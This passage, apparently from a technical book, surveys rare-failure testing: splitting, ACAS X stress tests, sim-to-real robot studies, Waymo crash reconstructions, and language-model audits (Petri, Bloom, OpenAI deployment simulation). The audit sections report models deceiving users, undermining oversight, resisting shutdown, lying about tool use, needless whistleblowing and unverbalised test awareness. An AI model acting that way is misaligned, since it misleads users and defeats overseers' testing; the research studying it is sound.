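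The tester starts 5,400 flights, of which about 540 reach the first distance. The tester saves the complete state of each at that moment and makes ten copies, which continue with fresh random gusts. About 540 of these copies reach the second distance, and the tester copies them in the same way. After six rounds, the product of the six success rates is an estimate of P. With n flights in a round, each success rate has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1n), or 9/n, so the relative variance of the product is about 54/n. When n is 5,400, the relative error is 10%, and the test takes 32,400 partial flights instead of 100 million full ones. In practice the reduction is smaller, because copies of the same flight resemble each other.

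If the drone is adaptive, each saved state has to include its learned parameters and memory, because otherwise the copies would continue with a different system. The measure of closeness to failure also needs useful intermediate values. Uesato and colleagues did not use subset simulation, a form of splitting, because their tests recorded only whether the agent failed.

Chaos can make splitting useless, because copying a run helps only if that run is more likely to fail than the others. Take the logistic map at r = 4 with a random disturbance of about a millionth at each step, and suppose a run fails if x lands in some tiny range at step 60. Copies made at step 20 pass the predictability horizon long before step 60. By then, copies of every run have the same chance of failing, so copying a run that looked likely to fail at step 20 is no better than starting a new one. If a ten-minute flight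 has a predictability horizon of five seconds, splitting can help only if the danger builds up in about the last five seconds before the crash.

Some quantities stay predictable longer than the system's motion does. Suppose a drone's gain drifts in turbulent air as steadily as the gain in Rohrs's controller did. A flight whose gain is halfway to the limit is then closer to failure than one whose gain has barely moved, even if nobody can predict the drone's position a minute later. The tester of a learning system may therefore do better to set the levels by the learned parameters than by the distance from the wall.

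### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A search program plays the part of the environment and learns by reinforcement learning to make the system fail. The method has three ingredients:

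- The state is everything in the simulator at a given moment, including the positions of the aircraft and the memory of the collision-avoidance system.
- The disturbance is what the search program chooses at each step. In the ACAS X tests, it decided how the pilots flew when they were not following the system's instructions.
- The reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. At the end, the program receives a bonus if the aircraft nearly collided, or a penalty equal to the distance by which they missed.

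Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program maximises the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances. A large enough bonus makes any failure score better than any run without one. The program therefore searches for disturbances that bring the aircraft closer together until it finds a near collision, and then searches for more probable ones. Without the logarithms, it might have one pilot dive into the other aircraft, which would show little about ACAS X.

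The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with its internal state hidden. Lee and colleagues therefore had the search program choose only the seed for the simulator's random numbers at each step. The search program can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds up to that point. From there, it tries a seed that has led to high rewards or one it has rarely tried, then uses random seeds for the rest of the flight. Afterward, it updates its estimate of how good each choice was and starts again.

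The team searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated flights for each. In 18 of them, the program found a near collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random sampling with the same amount of computing time found none. In many of these cases, several factors combined. For example, two aircraft might cross in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond to an instruction to climb, so that the other aircraft is above by the time the pilot follows it.

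Among 100 encounters between three aircraft, the program found 25 near collisions. In some of these, all three aircraft received an instruction to climb, so they did not separate vertically as they came closer together horizontally. This fault arises because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. Its developers already knew of the fault and were working on it.

The search program found near collisions in 18% of encounters because it chooses what the pilots do, so this figure doesn't measure how often failures would normally occur. In separate tests of a later version, using almost six million encounters generated from the same kind of air-traffic model, a near collision occurred in about 0.017%. The probability of the path the search finds may also understate the risk, because many slightly less likely paths may together contribute far more. When the search finds nothing, as in the other 82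 encounters, the tester cannot tell whether the encounter is safe or the search failed.

The probabilities also come from a model of pilots, which can be wrong. In some of the near collisions, an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think this is even rarer than their model implies, because ACAS X alerts pilots to nearby aircraft before it gives an instruction, and the simulator did not include these alerts.

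A variant of the method compares two systems by running both with the same seeds and searching for encounters in which only one fails. Among 27,000 flight paths from 2,700 encounters, it found 28 in which ACAS X had a near collision but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. When it searched for near collisions that only TCAS had, it found 39. A developer could test an update to an adaptive system in the same way, by running the old and new versions side by side and searching for failures that only the new version has.

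Chaos limits this search for the same reason it limits splitting. Changing one early seed leads to an unrelated ending, so the rewards are a poor guide to which early choices are worth repeating. The ACAS X encounters lasted at most about 50 seconds, so small differences had little time to grow.

### Auditing language models with Petri and Bloom

Since the work on ACAS X (2018) and the driving tests (2023), developers have applied a similar kind of search to language models, using one model to make up situations in which to test another. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool of this kind. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" (unrelated to the seeds of a random-number generator) that describes a situation and a behaviour to look for. In one such situation, the tested model advises the clients of a wealth-management firm and finds a file showing that its instructions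 will change the next day to favour high-risk investments, which would earn the firm higher fees.

An auditor model then writes the tested model's instructions, invents tools and files, plays the user, and makes up what the tools return. If the tested model refuses, the auditor can take the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach, much as the ACAS X search returned to an earlier moment of a flight. Finally, a judge model scores the conversation on 36 scales for behaviors such as deceiving the user or trying to avoid being shut down.

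In October 2025, Anthropic used 111 of these instructions to test 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. The tests produced cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and help with harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 performed best overall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic found concerning.

When acting as agents inside a fictional company, some models also tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. They sometimes did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water into the sea. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly responding to how the story was structured. If so, how often they report wrongdoing in an audit depends partly on how the auditor tells the story.

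Petri is for discovering behaviours, whereas Bloom measures one that a researcher has already chosen. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. One model works out what the behaviour involves, then writes many scenarios that might provoke it. The model then plays the user and the tools in each scenario, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. Bloom reports the share of conversations that score 7 or more. The team measured four behaviours in 16 models, including sabotage when instructed and a bias towards the model's own work.

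One test of whether Bloom detects real differences compared models instructed to show unusual traits with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, and reading the conversations showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations.

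These checks show that Bloom can recognise a behaviour and detect large differences in how often it occurs, but not how often it occurs in real use. The rate measured in a test depends partly on which instructions the researchers include. Suppose ten of Petri's 111 instructions could lead a model to deceive its user, and it does so in five. Dropping 50 instructions unrelated to deception would raise its deception rate from 4.5% (5 in 111) to 8.2% (5 in 61), although the model has not changed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which enlarged the set to 181 instructions, calls the share of instructions that could provoke a given behaviour "largely arbitrary" and advises readers to compare models rather than rely on absolute scores.

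In importance-sampling terms, the auditor draws situations from q, but nobody has calculated the weights. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of audits of one kind of situation. If that situation arises in one real conversation in 10,000, it accounts for 3 cases of misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations, but if it arises in one in ten million, it accounts for 3 per 100 million, and the audit result is 30% in both cases. To calculate the weights, a developer would need data on ordinary user traffic. The auditor would also have to stop adjusting its approach to what the tested model does, or the developer would have to correct for those adjustments.

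The choice of auditor also affects the scores. One of the ten traits in the Bloom tests was growing more cheerful as a conversation went on. The instructed model's average score on this trait was about six points higher than the ordinary model's when other models played the user, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did. The amount of reasoning the evaluating model does can also change rankings. Gupta and colleagues varied it while ranking four Claude models by how much they favoured their own work. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.38, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was always the least biased, but the order of the other three changed.

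Audits can also be unrealistic in ways that the tested model can detect. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the instructions and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Across Claude models, these changes reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47%, counting only cases in which a model's output stated that it was being tested. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, although several took less initiative, perhaps because they missed opportunities that the auditor now hid among routine material.

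Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code. On their measure of how hard it is to tell an audit from real use, the average score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly. Dish, an add-on to the auditing tool Petri, goes further by running the tested model inside the software that surrounds it in real use. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that took over Petri from Anthropic, reports in *Petri Dish* that this brings the measured behaviour closer to that of the deployed agent.

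A more realistic audit still doesn't supply the missing weights, and it covers only one conversation unless the auditor invents a longer history. To search for failures that appear only after an assistant has kept notes for months, the auditor would have to write plausible notes or let the assistant accumulate them over many simulated sessions.

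## How well simulation predicts robots and vehicles

A simulator might make a policy look safer or more dangerous than it is in reality, so researchers run the same policy in both places and compare the results. They have done this with robots since the 1990s, but almost always in frozen tests, where the policy has finished learning.

### Noise and the reality gap

*Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) describes an early comparison of simulated and real robot behaviour. The team used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, and built a simulator from measurements of its motors and its light and infrared sensors, including how much the readings varied. They then evolved small neural networks to avoid obstacles or to drive towards a lamp. For each task, they evolved five networks with no noise in the simulator, five with the amount of noise they had measured,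 and five with double that amount. They loaded each network onto the real robot and scored it out of 10 on how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour.

| Simulated noise | Match, avoiding obstacles | Match, seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The scores are subjective and each average covers only five networks, but the pattern is the same in both tasks, and individual cases help explain it. One network evolved without noise circled the simulated arena forever by turning exactly 90 degrees at each wall. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off this route and hit obstacles on the side where its network did not use the sensors.

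A network evolved with double noise had the opposite problem. When the robot faced the lamp, the light on its two sensors was slightly too weak to drive it forward. In the simulator, random noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, moving the robot forward. The real sensors were less noisy, and the real robot mostly jittered from side to side.

Both networks depended on an error in the simulator because evolution selected them for their simulated scores. A simulated score is the policy's true quality plus an error, so picking the highest score favours policies whose errors raise their scores the most. Suppose 100 policies are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be about 12.5 points too high on average. With 10,000 policies, it will be about 19 points too high.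 A simulator can therefore be accurate for policies chosen at random and still give far too high a score to the one that training produces.

A system that retrains itself in a simulator during use, like Pan and colleagues' drone, continues this selection after release. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) took ten policies for each of two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a walking figure, and trained them a little more inside a flawed learned model of the task. They then measured the effect outside the model, in a simulator that served as the "real" environment. Average scores there fell by 22 points for the cheetah, where policies had scored between 40 and 116, and by 28.5 points for the walker, where they had scored between 24 and 171. Average scores inside the model did not rise, so exploiting the model's errors cannot fully explain the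 drop.

### Correlation between simulated and real results

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed judging a simulator by how well it predicts which policies do best in reality. They made a 3D scan of a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles and loaded it into Habitat, the simulator behind a 2019 navigation contest. Nine policies drove a wheeled robot along 15 routes, three times each, in both the real room and its copy, 810 runs in all. The team averaged each policy's scores separately for the room and the copy, then calculated the correlation between the two averages across the nine policies. A correlation of 1 means that the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

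With the contest's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded on nearly every simulated run, but their real success rates varied widely. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, while the real robot stopped on contact. The policies had learned to use the sliding to cut corners.

The team then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of motor noise. The best setting had sliding off and raised the correlation to 0.844. On a second measure, which also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the simulator put five of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order, down from nine. The average difference between a policy's simulated and real scores on this measure fell from 0.14 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1.

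These figures probably overstate the improved simulator's accuracy, because the team chose its settings using the same nine policies and the same room. A fairer test would use new policies in a new room. The best setting also had no motor noise, which seems to contradict Jakobi and colleagues. Kadian and colleagues suspect that the noise model, which they took from earlier measurements, did not match their robot.

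*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared simulated and real results on four robot tasks. Scores on a standard benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real results, so a team choosing by benchmark score would have tended to pick the worse option. The correlation was 0.895 for simulations built to resemble the real set-ups.

### Ranking policies and predicting failure rates

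Simulated failure rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. Suppose three versions of a policy fail in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs but in 11%, 12% and 13% of real ones. The correlation is perfect, so the simulator ranks the versions correctly and is good for choosing between them. But if the limit for release is 5%, all three pass in simulation even though their real failure rates are more than twice the limit.

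Ariq and Ahmad explain why a simulator can rank policies correctly despite such errors. The error in the predicted difference between two policies equals the difference between their individual errors, so any error they share cancels out. Their learned models ordered about 98% of policy pairs correctly for the cheetah and 90% for the walker. Errors cancel less reliably when two policies get into different situations, because the model may then be wrong about each in a different way. An update to an adaptive system can lead it into different situations, so a simulator that ranked last year's versions correctly may misrank this year's.

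Ariq and Ahmad also tried starting both policies in a pair from the same states, so that the model's errors for the two would be correlated and they would need fewer real runs. Over runs of 500 steps, the correlation was only 0.007 for the cheetah and 0.09 for the walker. The policies' paths diverged too quickly for the shared start to keep the errors correlated, which is also why shared seeds are of limited use in chaotic environments.

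### Domain randomisation

If nobody knows exactly how the simulator is wrong, one option is to train the policy in many different versions of it. Jakobi and colleagues had already discussed adding extra noise to blur a simulator's faults, and found inconclusive support for it. The modern form, domain randomisation, varies the simulator's settings as well:

1. The engineers list settings that might be wrong, such as friction, weight, lighting and sensor delay.
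2. They choose a range for each setting, ideally from measurements.
3. At the start of each training run, the simulator draws a random value from every range.
4. The training program improves the policy's average score over all these runs.

Because friction changes from run to run, the policy can no longer rely on one exact value. Kadian and colleagues mention a four-legged robot that learned to walk this way in simulation and then walked in reality.

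A policy suited to every version of the simulation may be too cautious for most of them. For example, a robot driving towards a wall at 2 m/s needs about 0.26 m to stop on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and 0.51 m at 0.4. If its training covers this range and it cannot sense the friction, it has to brake 0.51 m from the wall on every floor, so it stops 25 cm short of the wall on the floor with more grip. If it then meets a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.2, it needs 1.02 m and hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. Extending the training range to 0.2 would prevent this collision, but the robot would then brake about a metre from the wall on every floor.

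An adaptive policy can avoid part of this drawback by identifying the conditions it is in. Eschmann and colleagues' network, which learned from 1,000 different simulated drones, does this within a flight. But domain randomisation covers only the variations that its designers include. Some of the real drones bobbed, apparently because of a late velocity signal, and varying the simulated drones' weight and thrust, however widely, does not reproduce that delay.

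Testers can use the same procedure to evaluate a finished policy under different conditions. The overall failure rate then depends on the ranges they choose, as Petri's rates depend on its set of instructions. Results for each condition are therefore more informative than a single average.

### Learned world models

Conventional simulators require engineers to write down the physics and build every object. Since 2025, several robotics groups have instead tested policies inside learned world models, networks trained on recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. The policy chooses an action based on the generated images, and the model then generates the next ones.

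*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares simulated results with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. A Google DeepMind team built the simulator by further training the company's Veo video generator on robot recordings. In ordinary conditions, eight versions of a policy attempted 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. People watched the generated videos and judged whether each attempt succeeded. The simulated results ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their real success rates.

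The team also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects, toys or backgrounds, and then recreated these scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would cause the most trouble, followed by a new background. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across conditions was 0.86.

Testing a robot in a world model can also reveal dangerous behaviour without anyone getting hurt. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. It also followed an instruction to close a laptop while scissors were lying on the keyboard. The team reproduced both behaviours on the real robot using props.

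However, each simulated run lasted only eight seconds, which is too short to show most kinds of learning during use. Objects also sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) also found that their model preserved rankings but did not reliably simulate realistic contact between the arm and objects.

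Some later models' predictions correlate almost perfectly with real results. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies on a public leaderboard of real robot trials, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six. With so few policies, a correlation can be this high just because some policies are much better than others. The second test also gave the model each policy's sequence of actions, so the policy did not react to the generated images. It therefore checks whether the model predicts the results of given actions, but not whether the policy would choose the same actions inside the model.

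A model's predictions can correlate strongly with true success rates and still misrank the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested models on eight policies, using a conventional simulator in place of reality. One model had a correlation of 0.91. The three best policies had true success rates of 79%, 82% and 85%, but the model predicted 67%, 69.3% and 66.7%. It therefore ranked the best policy last of the three and put that policy's failure rate at 33.3% instead of 15%. The paper's own model ranked all eight policies correctly, and its predictions were all within seven percentage points of the true rates.

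Lowering every simulated score by a standard amount would not correct these errors, because they go in both directions. The Veo model and the one above gave scores that were too low, but the model in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) gave slightly higher scores than the real robot got. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models generated successful endings for failed grasps. Based on a line fitted to their results, a policy that always fails would appear to succeed 8.7% of the time.

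A model can also predict the failure rate accurately while misrepresenting how the robot fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that grasps a cloth and drops it, while in the generated video it reaches for the basket instead. Both runs count as failures, but an engineer who saw only the video would try to fix the robot's choice of target when the fault was in its grip. Across seven models, the predicted frequencies of planning and execution failures were off by between 15.9 and 33.5 percentage points on average. The team also chose pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate dropped sharply from one to the other. The models understated the drop in 95.2% of these comparisons, so a tester relying on them would tend to set the limits of the safe operating domain too wide. These figures also use a conventional simulator as the reference.

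All these comparisons use a fixed set of policies. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model.

### Combining simulated and real trials

A tester who can afford a few real trials can use them to correct the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, adapted a statistical method called prediction-powered inference for this. The tester runs n cases both in reality and in simulation, and a further N cases only in simulation. In its simplest form, the estimate of the policy's real average score is

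(average simulated score in the N extra cases) + (average of real score minus simulated score in the n paired cases)

The second term measures the simulator's bias. If both sets of cases come from the same distribution, the estimate is correct on average no matter how biased the simulator is.

The team tested the method on a robot arm that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and now had to do the same with other objects. A score of 1 meant complete success, and lower scores gave credit for partial success. In the paired cases, which covered 60 objects, the average score was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, so the correction was the difference, 0.058. The average over 700 further simulated objects was 0.174, and adding the correction gives a combined estimate of 0.232. The simulator alone would have given a figure a quarter lower.

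The real trials alone gave 0.246, so the benefit of the simulated trials was a narrower margin of error. The real scores had a variance of 0.104 across objects, but the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of only 0.054, because the simulator often predicted correctly which objects were difficult. With many simulated cases, almost all the uncertainty comes from this smaller variance. The 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved more than a quarter of the real trials. The ratio of the variances alone would suggest a saving of nearly half, but Badithela and colleagues used a cautious interval that holds for small samples.

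The method helps only if the differences vary less than the real scores do. If σ_real and σ_sim are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and c is their correlation, this requires

c > σ_sim / (2σ_real)

When simulated and real scores vary equally, their correlation has to exceed 0.5 for simulated trials to narrow the confidence interval. In another experiment, a stronger policy averaged 0.983 in reality and 0.932 in simulation. The simulator's bias was small, but the correlation was −0.05, so the simulator did not predict which cases would go wrong. The differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, compared with 0.014 for the real scores alone, so adding simulated trials did not narrow the interval.

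The extra cases must also resemble the real ones. The team used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and took the extra simulated ones from online libraries. In a third experiment, the average simulated score was 0.820 for the paired cases and 0.772 for the library objects. This difference could be due to chance, but if the library objects were harder, the combined estimate would be too low, and the correction would not reveal it. Kadian-style tuning of the simulator would not fix this either, because the error would come from the choice of objects.

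*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to fine manipulation tasks. The correction is less useful for rare failures. If a policy succeeds in all 60 real trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three, and the simulator may be missing the failures that those trials were too few to reveal. For an adaptive system, the correction is also specific to the version that ran the paired trials. A later version may need a different correction, which means more real trials after each major update.

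### Waymo's reconstructions and crash rates

Road vehicles provide far more real experience than laboratory robots. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from in and around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software in simulation. The software avoided every crash in the 52 runs where it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation. In the 39 runs where it replaced the other driver, it avoided 32 crashes and made four less severe. The remaining three, in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, did not change.

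Waymo researchers later compared the crash rates of the company's driverless cars and human drivers in the same cities (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, 2025). The cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the human benchmark, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

The software avoided 84 of the 91 simulated crashes, or 92%, but this percentage and the observed one measure different things. The simulated figure is a share of crashes that humans had, and it counts some crashes twice, once from each driver's position. It cannot include crashes that only the software would cause, such as a crash after misreading an unusual object, whereas the observed rate does. A close match could therefore be a coincidence, and a poor match would not show which part of the simulation was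 wrong.

The later figures also provide little evidence about deaths, which were the subject of the reconstructions. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would be weak evidence. The software, the cities and the traffic had also changed. Waymo's own staff carried out both studies. The road results are still good evidence that the cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they do not test the simulator's accuracy.

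A direct test would require Waymo to publish a predicted rate for each type of crash before releasing a particular software version on a given set of roads, and then count the crashes. A large fleet could gather enough data between updates to check the predictions for minor collisions, but not for deaths.

### Doyle's catch

In 2010, David Alderson and the control engineer John Doyle argued that simulation and prototyping tools had become so powerful that a team could demonstrate almost anything under sufficiently idealised conditions. A working product must also be robust enough for conditions that are not ideal, and a demonstration does not show that it is. The safety researcher David Woods later named this problem Doyle's catch.

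The original Habitat result fits the argument. Nearly every policy looked close to perfect in a simulator where hitting a wall did no harm, but some then did well on the real robot and others did badly. *WorldFailBench* also found that most of the models it tested made policies look less sensitive to small changes in the scene than they were.

Simulated results can still be useful. After changes as simple as switching off sliding, Habitat predicted much of the difference between policies, and simulations with the Veo model revealed unsafe behaviour that the real robot then repeated. But in each case the researchers knew how far to trust the simulator only because they also ran real trials. Kadian and colleagues' robot drove for about 40 hours to check simulated runs that take less than a minute. The successful comparisons also involved a single room or a tabletop, for seconds or minutes at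 a time, so they provide little evidence about a system that adapts for months.

Making the simulator harsher than reality does not always remove the need for real trials. The Khepera that jittered in front of the lamp failed because its network had learned in a simulator with twice the real noise, and the real world had too little noise for it.

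## How well simulation predicts language-model systems

A robot simulator has to imitate floors, motors and cameras, whereas most of a chatbot's surroundings are text, and the company that runs it has millions of real conversations on record. OpenAI has used such records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, then checked the forecasts against real use.

### Deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method in five steps:

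1. The team draws recent conversations with the current model at random and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The team fixes the instructions for a set of graders, language models that each look for one kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
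5. After release, the same graders read real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

The method is replay with one free step at the end, and nobody answers the new reply.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four successive GPT-5 models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026, after software removed identifying details. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from producing sexual content to lying about what a software tool returned. The sample excludes enterprise accounts, the Codex coding agent and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts cover only part of the models' use. The forecasts also predict what the graders will flag, which may differ from what the model does. If a grader misses some kind of deception both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate.

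OpenAI's older tests, Challenging Prompts, reuse real messages that made earlier models misbehave. They cover nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 changes in rate over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the older tests in seven (54%). But the two methods disagreed in only five cases, and three of those concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe reply in the older tests for that category, so those tests predicted no change. Across all 27 changes, simulation was right 20 times and the older tests 16 times.

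### Assuming that nothing changes

A simpler method, which needs no simulation, is to forecast that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved in use, the team registered the hypothesis that simulation would be more accurate than this method. The results did not support the hypothesis. Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

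| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

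In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums but acts as though it had searched for something. Simulation predicted that this would become much rarer. Instead, it became about three times as common, and the forecast was 21 times too low. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better where it mattered most. Its forecast was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But nobody knows before release which rates will change. Choosing the categories afterwards also puts the old rate at a disadvantage, because it is then wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every case.

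OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, forecasts and observed rates correlated at 0.91 over 60 pairs. Much of that correlation comes from lasting differences between categories, such as made-up facts being about 70 times as common as extremism. For GPT-5.4 alone, the paper's figures give a correlation with observed rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

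The team registered its first forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and these were not significantly better than either the old rates or the older tests. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, the team found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, and correcting them made simulation look less good. The final comparison with the older tests still favours simulation (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues caution against treating it as confirmation.

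### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real service, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, the team ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, using openings from its own real conversations. Any difference between this run and the observed rate comes from the environment, while any difference from the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, comes from the openings. The two errors multiply, so they can cancel out. For example, if the environment halves a rate and the openings double it, the forecast will match the observed rate despite both errors.

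Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The environment alone must therefore have lowered the calculator-hacking rate by a factor of at least eight. The team suspects that its test software generated replies differently from the live service, and has since fixed this.

The error from the openings comes partly from changes in what users ask and partly from the earlier replies in the recorded openings, which GPT-5.2 wrote. GPT-5.4 might have replied differently and received a different answer. This error stayed small, which is encouraging for successive models as similar as these, but Williams and colleagues warn that the result may not hold if a new model can do something quite new, such as use a new kind of tool. The typical category's rate varied more over the weeks of a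 single model's deployment than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the models' instructions during that time.

The method is better at finding a common new behaviour than at measuring how often it occurs. The team's audit found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, so the audit would have caught the behaviour before release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, even a million replies without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to three in a million.

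Outsiders cannot repeat the study because its conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the main study's version of this test, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to tool-using agents as in the other categories.

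Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge how models from several companies replied to WildChat openings. For 11 models that Anthropic's auditing tool Petri had also scored, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973, although Petri creates high-stakes situations and WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. They suggest two explanations. Ordinary chats may reveal a general quality that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failings. If the second is right, neither ranking would help much in judging the risk of a rare and serious failure.

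### Evaluation awareness

Another advantage of real openings is that they do not look like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2.

In the first, a separate copy of the model read each finished transcript and judged whether it came from real use or a test. It classed between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of those from simulated deployment. The copy seems to have relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

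The other two measures use the reasoning that the model wrote as it worked, because someone reading the finished transcript may notice things that the model missed. In tests for cheating and scheming, the model reasoned explicitly that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about how people were overseeing or grading it, which researchers call metagaming, in 62% to 76% of test cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. On all three measures, the rates in simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversation might detect the change in style.

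A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test without prompting in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so a tester who counted only these mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

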